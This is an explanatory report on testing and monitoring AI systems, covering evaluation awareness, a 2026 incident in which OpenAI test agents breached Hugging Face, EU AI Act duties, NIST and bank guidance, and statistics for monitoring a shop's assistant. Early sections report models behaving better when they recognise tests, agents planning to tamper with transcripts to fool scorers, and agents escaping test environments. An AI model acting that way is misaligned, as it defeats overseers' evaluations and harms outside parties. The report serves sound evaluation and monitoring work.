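Better monitoring is not enough on its own, because models may behave differently in tests. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often models expressed evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are in a test, in their reasoning. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Their experiments also indicated that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly.

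This could distort a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it recognises a test and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 10%, or 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 8.1%, and at 90% it would be 1.9%. The model would look safer as it recognised more tests, but would still misbehave in 10% of cases in ordinary use. The real distortion could be larger than an estimate based on the model's written reasoning, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

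In the 2026 transcripts, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts to fool the scorer. The figure covers only agents that had already found the message board, so it does not estimate how models behave in tests generally and cannot be compared with the 20.6%. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave well. These agents knew they were in a test, and their beliefs about how OpenAI would score it led them to behave worse.

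The conditions of a test can therefore bias the result in either direction. After the breach, OpenAI created a new evaluation to measure how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the harness and instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that the stripped-down test exaggerated the danger from the commercial product. But OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, and a model might recognise the new evaluation as a test too.

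A company that relies only on pre-release tests also misses models it never releases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but OpenAI wrote in its August report that it had never intended to release that research model. The model did harm during testing, so developers need to monitor tests and internal use as well as customers' traffic. They can also make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real traffic, as the worked programme does later.

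### OpenAI's changes and the open questions

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped its training by July 25. It also blocked ExploitGym and began to restrict the routes from its research systems to the internet. Its August report describes several changes to monitoring and testing:

- OpenAI is extending automated review of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. Its earlier efforts had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents.
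- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- New software will let responders stop a particular type of test across the company.
- Evaluations will cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, and will look for unauthorised actions, deception and misuse of communication between agents.

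The rule on pausing addresses the mistake of June 27, when responders understood much of what was happening and still let the test run. How much the rule disrupts testing will depend on how many alerts are false, which OpenAI does not report. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and called the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI developed the system after studying this incident, so catching it would be weaker evidence that the system works than catching an unfamiliar one.

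Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed these improvements in the August reports. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response and planned fixes, the earlier incidents during training, and the later attack on the company's own infrastructure. The investigators also could not run the research model to test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. In late July, just before this investigation began, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and training data. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

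The legal consequences were also unclear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and about when companies must disclose such incidents. OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons and does not cover these questions.

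## What the law asks for: testing and monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The breach of Hugging Face raised the question of when a company must report harm done by its AI. The European Union's main rules on this are in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The Act makes testing before release and monitoring in use separate duties, and divides them between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

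### Who has to do what

Most of the Act's testing and monitoring rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that are part of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's refund assistant would be in neither group. A tool that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, so it is a better example here.

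Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions of "provider" and "deployer" used to divide these duties. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For a screening tool, the provider is usually the software company and the deployer is the employer.

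| Article | Who | Duty | Evidence that would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks and test the system before release | Results compared with metrics and thresholds chosen in advance |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve and maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Scored tests of the whole system, including faulty inputs and attacks |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | A working log of the events needed to trace risks |
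| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use and keep its logs | Stored logs, records of reviews, warnings sent to the provider |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | A monitoring plan, and data from use with enough labelled cases to check accuracy |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | A dated report on the incident and the system's likely role in it |
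| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and track serious incidents | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests, with incident records |

Article 9 requires the provider to choose its metrics and thresholds before it tests. Suppose a company found that its tool agreed with expert recruiters on 84% of applications, and only then decided that 80% was good enough. The test would be weak evidence, because the company could have chosen a threshold to fit any result.

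Article 15 requires the provider to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a number. The provider must state the level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use, so an employer has a figure to check. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a good benchmark score for the language model inside a screening tool would not be enough to show that the tool performs well.

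Article 12 is the provision closest to the traffic records that a gateway keeps. It requires the system to be able to record events that help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to record. A gateway log could supply much of this record, but telemetry alone would not include the screening tool's scores or decisions.

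Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for Jake Moffatt, whose screenshot reached Air Canada 86 days after the chat, but far too short for Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023 over rejections going back to 2017.

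Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data actively throughout the system's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

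The Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which could cover unlawful discrimination by a screening tool. But the provider may never become aware of the discrimination if it reviews rejections only one at a time. For such harms, reporting under Article 73 depends on the analysis that Article 72 requires.

Article 55 applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. A company that builds a high-risk product on such a model must still test the product.

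Article 55 probably would not have covered the whole Hugging Face breach. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model. The exclusion would be harder to apply to the others, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, and the Act does not specify how to treat a test that escapes into the real world.

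### What applies in December 2026

The European Union split the start dates in the Omnibus according to the type of system:

- **August 2, 2025:** Article 55 began to apply. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.
- **August 2, 2026:** Articles 72 and 73 began to apply, at least on paper.
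- **December 2, 2027:** Articles 9, 12, 15 and 26 begin to apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools.
- **August 2, 2028:** The same four articles begin to apply to Annex I systems, such as those in medical devices.

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules, lists the two articles as applicable since August 2 to AI in Annex I products. But most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check.

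Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Nearly every high-risk system in use in December 2026 fits that description. Providers therefore probably have no enforceable duty under the Act yet to monitor these systems or report incidents, though an authority could read the text differently.

Under the exemption, a vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of a screening tool before December 2, 2027, can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. For a tool built on a language model, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design. The Claude Code regressions show that changing even a few lines of instructions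 can affect quality, but it would be hard to argue that every such edit creates a new design.

A ban that did take effect on December 2, 2026 covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system is not intended for this can still break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse". Testing can show whether the output is reproducible, and monitoring and user reports can reveal misuse. An image generator with no incidents in its logs could still be illegal if a tester could reliably make it produce the banned material.

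### The monitoring template and the missing standards

The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the template is voluntary and providers will be able to adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. If the Commission takes until the deadline, vendors of hiring tools will get the guidance only three months before the rules on high-risk systems apply to them.

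The harmonised standards are also late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Omnibus urges the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but it sets no deadline for the standards, and the new start dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

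Without standards, each provider has to decide and defend what level of accuracy is appropriate. This gives providers some freedom, but two of them could test the same kind of hiring tool in ways that employers could not compare. Developers of general-purpose models can already rely on a code of practice to show compliance, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

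### Whether one kind of evidence could be enough

A company could not meet Article 15 with gateway logs alone. Article 9 requires testing before launch, when the company has no logs of ordinary use. Logs from an earlier version would not show whether that version's decisions were correct unless someone labelled them, which would turn them into an evaluation. Even labelled logs might not contain any of the attacks the system has to resist.

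Logs are useful for the other part of Article 15, which requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. Suppose a vendor declares that its screening tool agrees with expert recruiters on 90% of applications. A year later, recruiters label 200 recent applications drawn at random from the log, and the tool agrees with them on 168, or 84%. If the true rate were still 90%, the standard error for 200 cases would be √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The drop is almost three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The vendor could not have detected the drop from the log without the recruiters' labels.

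Benchmark scores could be part of a monitoring plan under Article 72 but could not replace data from use. The Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems", and a benchmark contains no such experience. It would also miss incidents and new kinds of applicants. This is still a closer case, because the provider may collect data from sources other than deployers, and a monthly benchmark would provide performance data throughout the system's life.

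Telemetry alone would not meet Article 72 either, because the data have to let the provider evaluate whether a high-risk system in use still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. The monitoring duty therefore includes some evaluation, and the provider may need the deployer's help to get the data.

Checking for bias in use is even harder, because it requires data on which groups applicants belong to. The Omnibus now lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain kinds of bias. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do so. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it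 has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These safeguards limit what a vendor can learn. An employer could calculate selection rates for its own applicants, but it could not use this permission to send their ethnic data to the vendor. The vendor would have to rely on totals from many employers, and the Omnibus does not require employers to calculate them.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many systems that their developers build on them. The Omnibus lets the Office order a company to provide access to its system, which could allow independent testing, and to keep the data needed to assess compliance.

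### What NIST found about monitoring in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. New York City's law on hiring tools is a local exception, and elsewhere companies rely mainly on voluntary guidance, which is still thin for monitoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, investigated the problem in its report AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme and developed six categories of monitoring:

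| Category | Question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable correct answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
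| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | A complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

A gateway helps most with operational monitoring and can contribute to the other categories, but its records are far from enough to answer questions about human flourishing. The human factors category had the widest range of difficulties. It also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the report suggests that researchers may have neglected it.

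Participants repeatedly complained about the missing standards. They often did not know what to measure, which tools they could trust, or what to do when a monitor detected something unusual. Each database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, so even counting incidents is difficult. The European Union's delayed standards could eventually help with some of this, but the report cites research that found existing international standards differ from the AI Act even in how they define an AI system.

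Every organisation in the supply chain has limited visibility. Model developers often do not know how customers use their models, and customers cannot inspect a model's internal workings or training data. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which bypass the company's gateway. An employer with complete gateway logs could therefore still miss much of its employees' AI use.

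More visibility can harm privacy. A record without a name may still identify a person through timestamps and activity details, and privacy law or contracts may prevent a company from sharing its logs. Summaries of many conversations reduce the privacy risk but remove details that an investigator might need.

Rao and colleagues value tests before release, but point out that most take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". They recommend using monitoring results to improve later tests. Their own evidence comes from participants' comments and from papers, and does not measure how often each problem occurs. A category may have attracted few comments because it is well understood or because the workshops lacked people who work on it.

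### How US banks check their models

American bank supervisors have long asked for the combination of evidence that the AI Act will require. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. In its version, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to validate models, monitor them and compare their outputs with what later happened. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

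On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps three kinds of check:

1. Conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions and data.
2. Outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real events.
3. Ongoing monitoring, which examines whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

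Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

Outcomes analysis is easier for lending than for most uses of AI because the bank eventually learns whether each borrower defaulted. Suppose a model estimates that each of 1,000 borrowers has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank would expect 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the defaults are independent. If 80 borrowers default, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the bank should find out why. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the defaults were not independent.

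Even here, the bank sees outcomes only for the people it lent to. It never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so ordinary outcomes analysis could miss a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers. Similarly, an employer does not learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. This would help with failures like OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A bank can have thorough validation reports and still make this mistake if nobody has the authority to act on them.

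The 2026 version is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that explains the score to a customer. The bank has to decide for itself what controls the chatbot needs.

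The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the change, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

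## One programme for both kinds of evidence: a customer-service assistant worked through

The shop with the refund assistant has to design its own controls, as a bank does for its chatbot, because the EU AI Act does not treat such an assistant as high-risk. Suppose the assistant now handles 50,000 conversations a week, on a model that the shop buys from an outside provider. The managers want to be able to make five claims about it. For each one they decide what evidence would support it, who is responsible, how often to check, and which result should make them act:

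| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Frequency | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is controlled | Gateway log compared with the provider's usage record; attempts by testers to see another customer's order | Security team | Log daily, tests monthly | A billed call missing from the log, or an order shown to the wrong person |
| Answers are accurate | 500 random conversations labelled by staff; LLM judge on all conversations | Customer-service manager | Weekly | Error rate clearly above 5%, or judge's flag rate up by a point |
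| Groups are treated alike | Paired tests; error rates by language | Analyst outside the assistant's team | Monthly and after each change | A gap too large to be chance |
| Harmful requests are refused | 300 attacks written by testers; reviewed filter alerts | Safety engineer | Monthly and after each change | Any serious failure |
| The model is the one approved | Version in the log; active probing | Platform engineer | Log daily, probes weekly | An unapproved version, or two failed probes in a row |

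Like the provider of a high-risk system, the managers should fill in the last column before they see any results. Each owner also needs the authority to withdraw the assistant or restore the previous version.

The trigger for probing is two failures in a row because an honest provider fails about one probe in twenty, and so fails two in a row only about one time in 400. For the access claim, the shop needs a record that its own gateway did not produce. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can export their usage by API key and model to find applications that still call old models. The shop could use a similar export to look for calls that bypassed its gateway.

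### What the provider shows and what the shop has to show

The provider can test its model, but it does not know the shop's returns policy, help pages or customers. The shop, as the deployer, has to test the complete assistant:

| Claim | From the model's provider | From the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Protection of the data it receives; usage records | Keys, customer sign-in, gateway log |
| Accuracy | General test results for the exact version | Error rate on the shop's own conversations |
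| Equal treatment | Bias tests of the model | Paired tests of the whole assistant; error rates by group |
| Refusals | Safety evaluations and adversarial tests | The same kinds of attack, with the shop's instructions and tools in place |
| Approved model | Dated version names and notice of changes | A log that matches the approved version; tests before each switch |

The shop cannot learn its own error rate from the provider's documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, reports results on difficult prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". These rates can help the shop compare two models, but they don't predict how often either would give a customer the wrong returns deadline.

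### How much a sample can prove

Accuracy takes the most work to establish, because staff have to compare answers with the shop's policies one by one. Say they label 300 random conversations from one week and find no false answers. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives approximately the same limit by dividing three by the number of cases when there are no failures.

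An upper bound of 1% still allows 500 false answers a week. To lower the bound to 0.1%, staff would have to label 3,000 conversations without finding an error. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000, more than half of the week's traffic.

In a larger sample of 500, they find 20 false answers, or 4%. A 95% interval for a share like this comes from Wilson's formula, where n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

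(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%, or between 1,300 and 3,050 conversations a week. Its width depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the traffic, so a shop a tenth of the size would need almost as many labels for the same precision.

This interval includes the managers' 5% limit, so the week's sample cannot show whether the assistant meets that limit. If the next three weeks give the same result, the total will be 80 errors in 2,000 conversations, and the interval will narrow to between 3.2% and just under 5%. A four-week wait is acceptable for a steady problem but too long for a sudden one.

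The labels can be wrong. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently label 80 test conversations with a food-ordering assistant. One marked 15 as defective and the other 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. A single reader will probably undercount errors, so the shop should have a second person label part of each sample.

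### Correcting a judge's score

An LLM judge with the shop's current policies in its prompt can score all 50,000 conversations. The 500 human labels show how far to trust it:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| All | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The judge caught 16 of the 20 false answers, a sensitivity of 0.80, and passed 456 of the 480 correct ones, a specificity of 0.95. But it flagged 8% of the conversations, twice the true error rate, because its 24 false alarms outnumbered its 16 correct flags, as happened with the safety filters.

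Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the corrected rate of false answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Over a week the judge flags 4,000 conversations, about 2,400 of them false alarms, and misses about 400 false answers.

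The corrected figure is very sensitive to the specificity. At a flagged rate of 8%, a specificity of 0.93 would imply a true rate of 1.4%, and 0.97 would imply 6.5%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, also had a judge that flagged too much. It bases its main results on the uncorrected estimate and on violations confirmed by mechanical checks, and uses the corrected figure only to see how much the judge's errors might matter.

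The shop knows the judge's error rates only from its 500 labels, so the corrected estimate is uncertain too. Its 95% interval, by Lee and colleagues' method, runs from roughly 1% to 7%. Ignoring the judge and counting the 20 errors would give a narrower interval. The correction becomes worthwhile as labels accumulate. After ten weeks the shop has 5,000 labels and could estimate each new week's error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

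*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a different method more dependable when the judge is weak. It starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust for chance differences between the labelled sample and all traffic. If the judge flags 8% of the sample but 9% of all traffic, the sample was probably a little better than the week as a whole, so the estimate should rise. The method multiplies the difference by the weight that minimises the uncertainty, about 0.39 for this judge, which raises the estimate from 4% to 4.4%. In this example, having the judge read all 50,000 conversations narrows the interval about as much as 200 more human labels would.

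The judge is more useful for detecting changes. Its weekly flag rate has a standard error of only about 0.12 percentage points, so a rise from 8% to 9.5% would be unmistakable. If the judge's error rates had not changed, that rise would mean the true rate had gone from 4% to 6%.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation out of 10,000, or five times a week. A random sample of 500 conversations has less than a 5% chance of containing a case. The sample also includes few conversations from small groups. If 6% of conversations are in Spanish, about 30 will be in the sample. Even if staff find no errors in those 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the error rate in Spanish conversations.

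The shop should add targeted sampling when a harm is rare and severe, when a group is too small for the random sample, or when a complaint or alert points to a particular kind of conversation. To compare Spanish and English, staff could label 300 conversations in each. If 27 of the Spanish ones and 12 of the English ones contain errors, the error rates are 9% and 4%. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, enough to justify looking for the cause.

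Results from targeted review distort the estimate of the overall error rate unless the shop reweights them. Suppose a risk score, based on signs such as a customer returning within a week, picks out 2,500 conversations, or 5% of the traffic. Staff label 250 of these and find 50 false answers (20%). They label 250 of the others and find 8 (3.2%). Pooling the two samples would give an overall rate of 11.6%, but weighting them by their share of traffic gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 3.2%, or 4.0%. This estimate is slightly less precise than one from 500 conversations chosen at random, but it gives staff 58 false answers to learn from instead of about 20.

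Pinterest uses a more refined version to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which posts with many views and high risk scores are more likely to appear. The estimate corrects for these unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples based on views alone.

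Every post keeps some chance of selection, so a worse risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. In a simulation, extreme weighting made the interval almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did. OpenAI has announced LASER, a method that combines classifiers and reasoning models to select the most useful conversations for safety evaluation.

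### How incidents and traffic improve the tests

A complaint about the 60-day refund promise should lead to more than a correction. The shop can turn it into a permanent test:

1. An engineer uses the trace to find the cause, in this case an old help page.
2. Staff search the logs for other customers who received the same promise, and contact them.
3. They write a test question from the conversation, leaving out the customer's details, and take the correct answer from the current policy.
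4. They add variants, such as a return on day 31, a gift, or the same question in Spanish.
5. They run the new questions on the assistant before and after the repair. If the faulty version passes, the questions do not reproduce the fault.

Ordinary traffic shows where the test set has gaps. If the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers and questions about them grow to 8% of conversations, a set of 500 questions that never mentions lockers no longer represents what customers ask. Evaluations also show staff where to look in the traffic. If testers discover that the assistant confuses refunds and exchanges when a customer mentions both, staff can search for such conversations and label them to find out how often the problem reaches customers.

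The test set needs upkeep. When the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 45 days, every stored answer that says 30 becomes wrong, so each answer should link to the policy page it is based on. Developers will also learn to pass questions they can see, so someone outside the team should keep part of the set hidden. If the team starts relying on good scores instead of A/B tests, it can run random audit experiments to check that the scores still predict better results for customers.

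### Re-testing after a change

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, who draw on experience of validating AI applications in financial institutions, list changes that should trigger regression tests. They include a new model, embedding model, retriever, prompt template, tool definition, guardrail or orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the steps). The shop can match the amount of testing to the change:

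| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| Model, or a new version of it | Full question set, replay of recent conversations, attacks, paired tests, new calibration of the judge |
| Instructions or a setting, such as reasoning effort | Full question set, with repeated runs |
| Help pages or search | Questions on the affected pages, with a check that the search finds the current page |
| Tools or permissions | Orders and refunds on a copy of the shop's systems; attempts to reach other customers' data |
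| Safety filter | Attacks and a set of harmless requests |
| Judge, or its prompt | Old and new judge on the same human-labelled conversations |

For most of these tests, the shop asks the old and new versions the same questions. It might count a question as passed if at least nine runs in ten are correct. Suppose 30 of 500 questions pass only on the old version and 14 pass only on the new one. McNemar's test for paired results gives (30 − 14)²/(30 + 14) = 5.8, above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the drop of about three percentage points in the pass rate is probably real. The shop should hold the release. A failure on a question that came from a serious incident should block the release regardless of the total.

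The repeated runs can show more than a pass or fail. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) run the same prompt many times, group answers with the same meaning, and use each group's share of the answers as a baseline. They measure a change by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. For example, the assistant might answer the question about the 40-day-old headphones "no" in 90 runs out of 100, "ask our staff" in 8 and "yes" in 2. If the counts after a change are 80, 8 and 12, the distance is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/2, or 0.10, and the share of false promises has risen from 2% to 12%. The method needs only the replies, so it works with a bought-in model. But it can miss rare answers, and each variation of the prompt adds to the cost.

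The model's provider makes some changes itself. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The customer who started the thread had asked whether the undated name for the mini model would keep working, and which version it would then refer to. The shop should call its model by the dated name, support-1-0814, because the version behind the general name, support-1, might change even when the shop has released nothing.

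Dated model names postpone a change but don't prevent it. According to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. An operator that needs three months to test a replacement could run out of time.

A new model can also invalidate the judge's calibration. Suppose its answers sound more authoritative, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while its specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.98. Suppose also that the true error rate rises from 4% to 6%. The judge then flags 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.02, or 5.5%, of answers. With the old calibration, the formula gives an estimated error rate of 0.6%, and the managers would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved greatly.

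Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, using two judges to mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison that used the same calibration for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The remedy is to label a fresh random sample after each change of model, before trusting the judge's figures.

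### Tests built from real conversations

Questions written by staff often look like test questions, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by building evaluations from real conversations. Its researchers outlined the idea in a 2025 blog post, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on several releases of GPT-5 models. The method has four main steps:

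1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a customer's or user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and use fixed graders to measure how often known kinds occur.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had previously made models misbehave. For behaviours that both methods covered and that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

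Replayed conversations also looked less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rates for replayed conversations were close to those for real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares how often another model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and in ordinary use.

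For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, though they were more accurate for behaviours whose frequency changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

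OpenAI's forecasts would not cover the shop, because the main study excluded traffic from the API and from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. But the shop can use the method on its own traffic. It could replay 2,000 conversations through a new model, use software to pick out the replies where the decision differs from the original, and have staff read only those and a random sample of the rest.

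Replay is difficult here because the assistant looks up orders and issues refunds, and a replay must not pay real customers. Williams and colleagues met the same problem with coding agents and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, a second model mistook the imitation for real tool use 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The shop's task is easier because it can reuse recorded lookups and run the remaining ones on a read-only copy of its order database.

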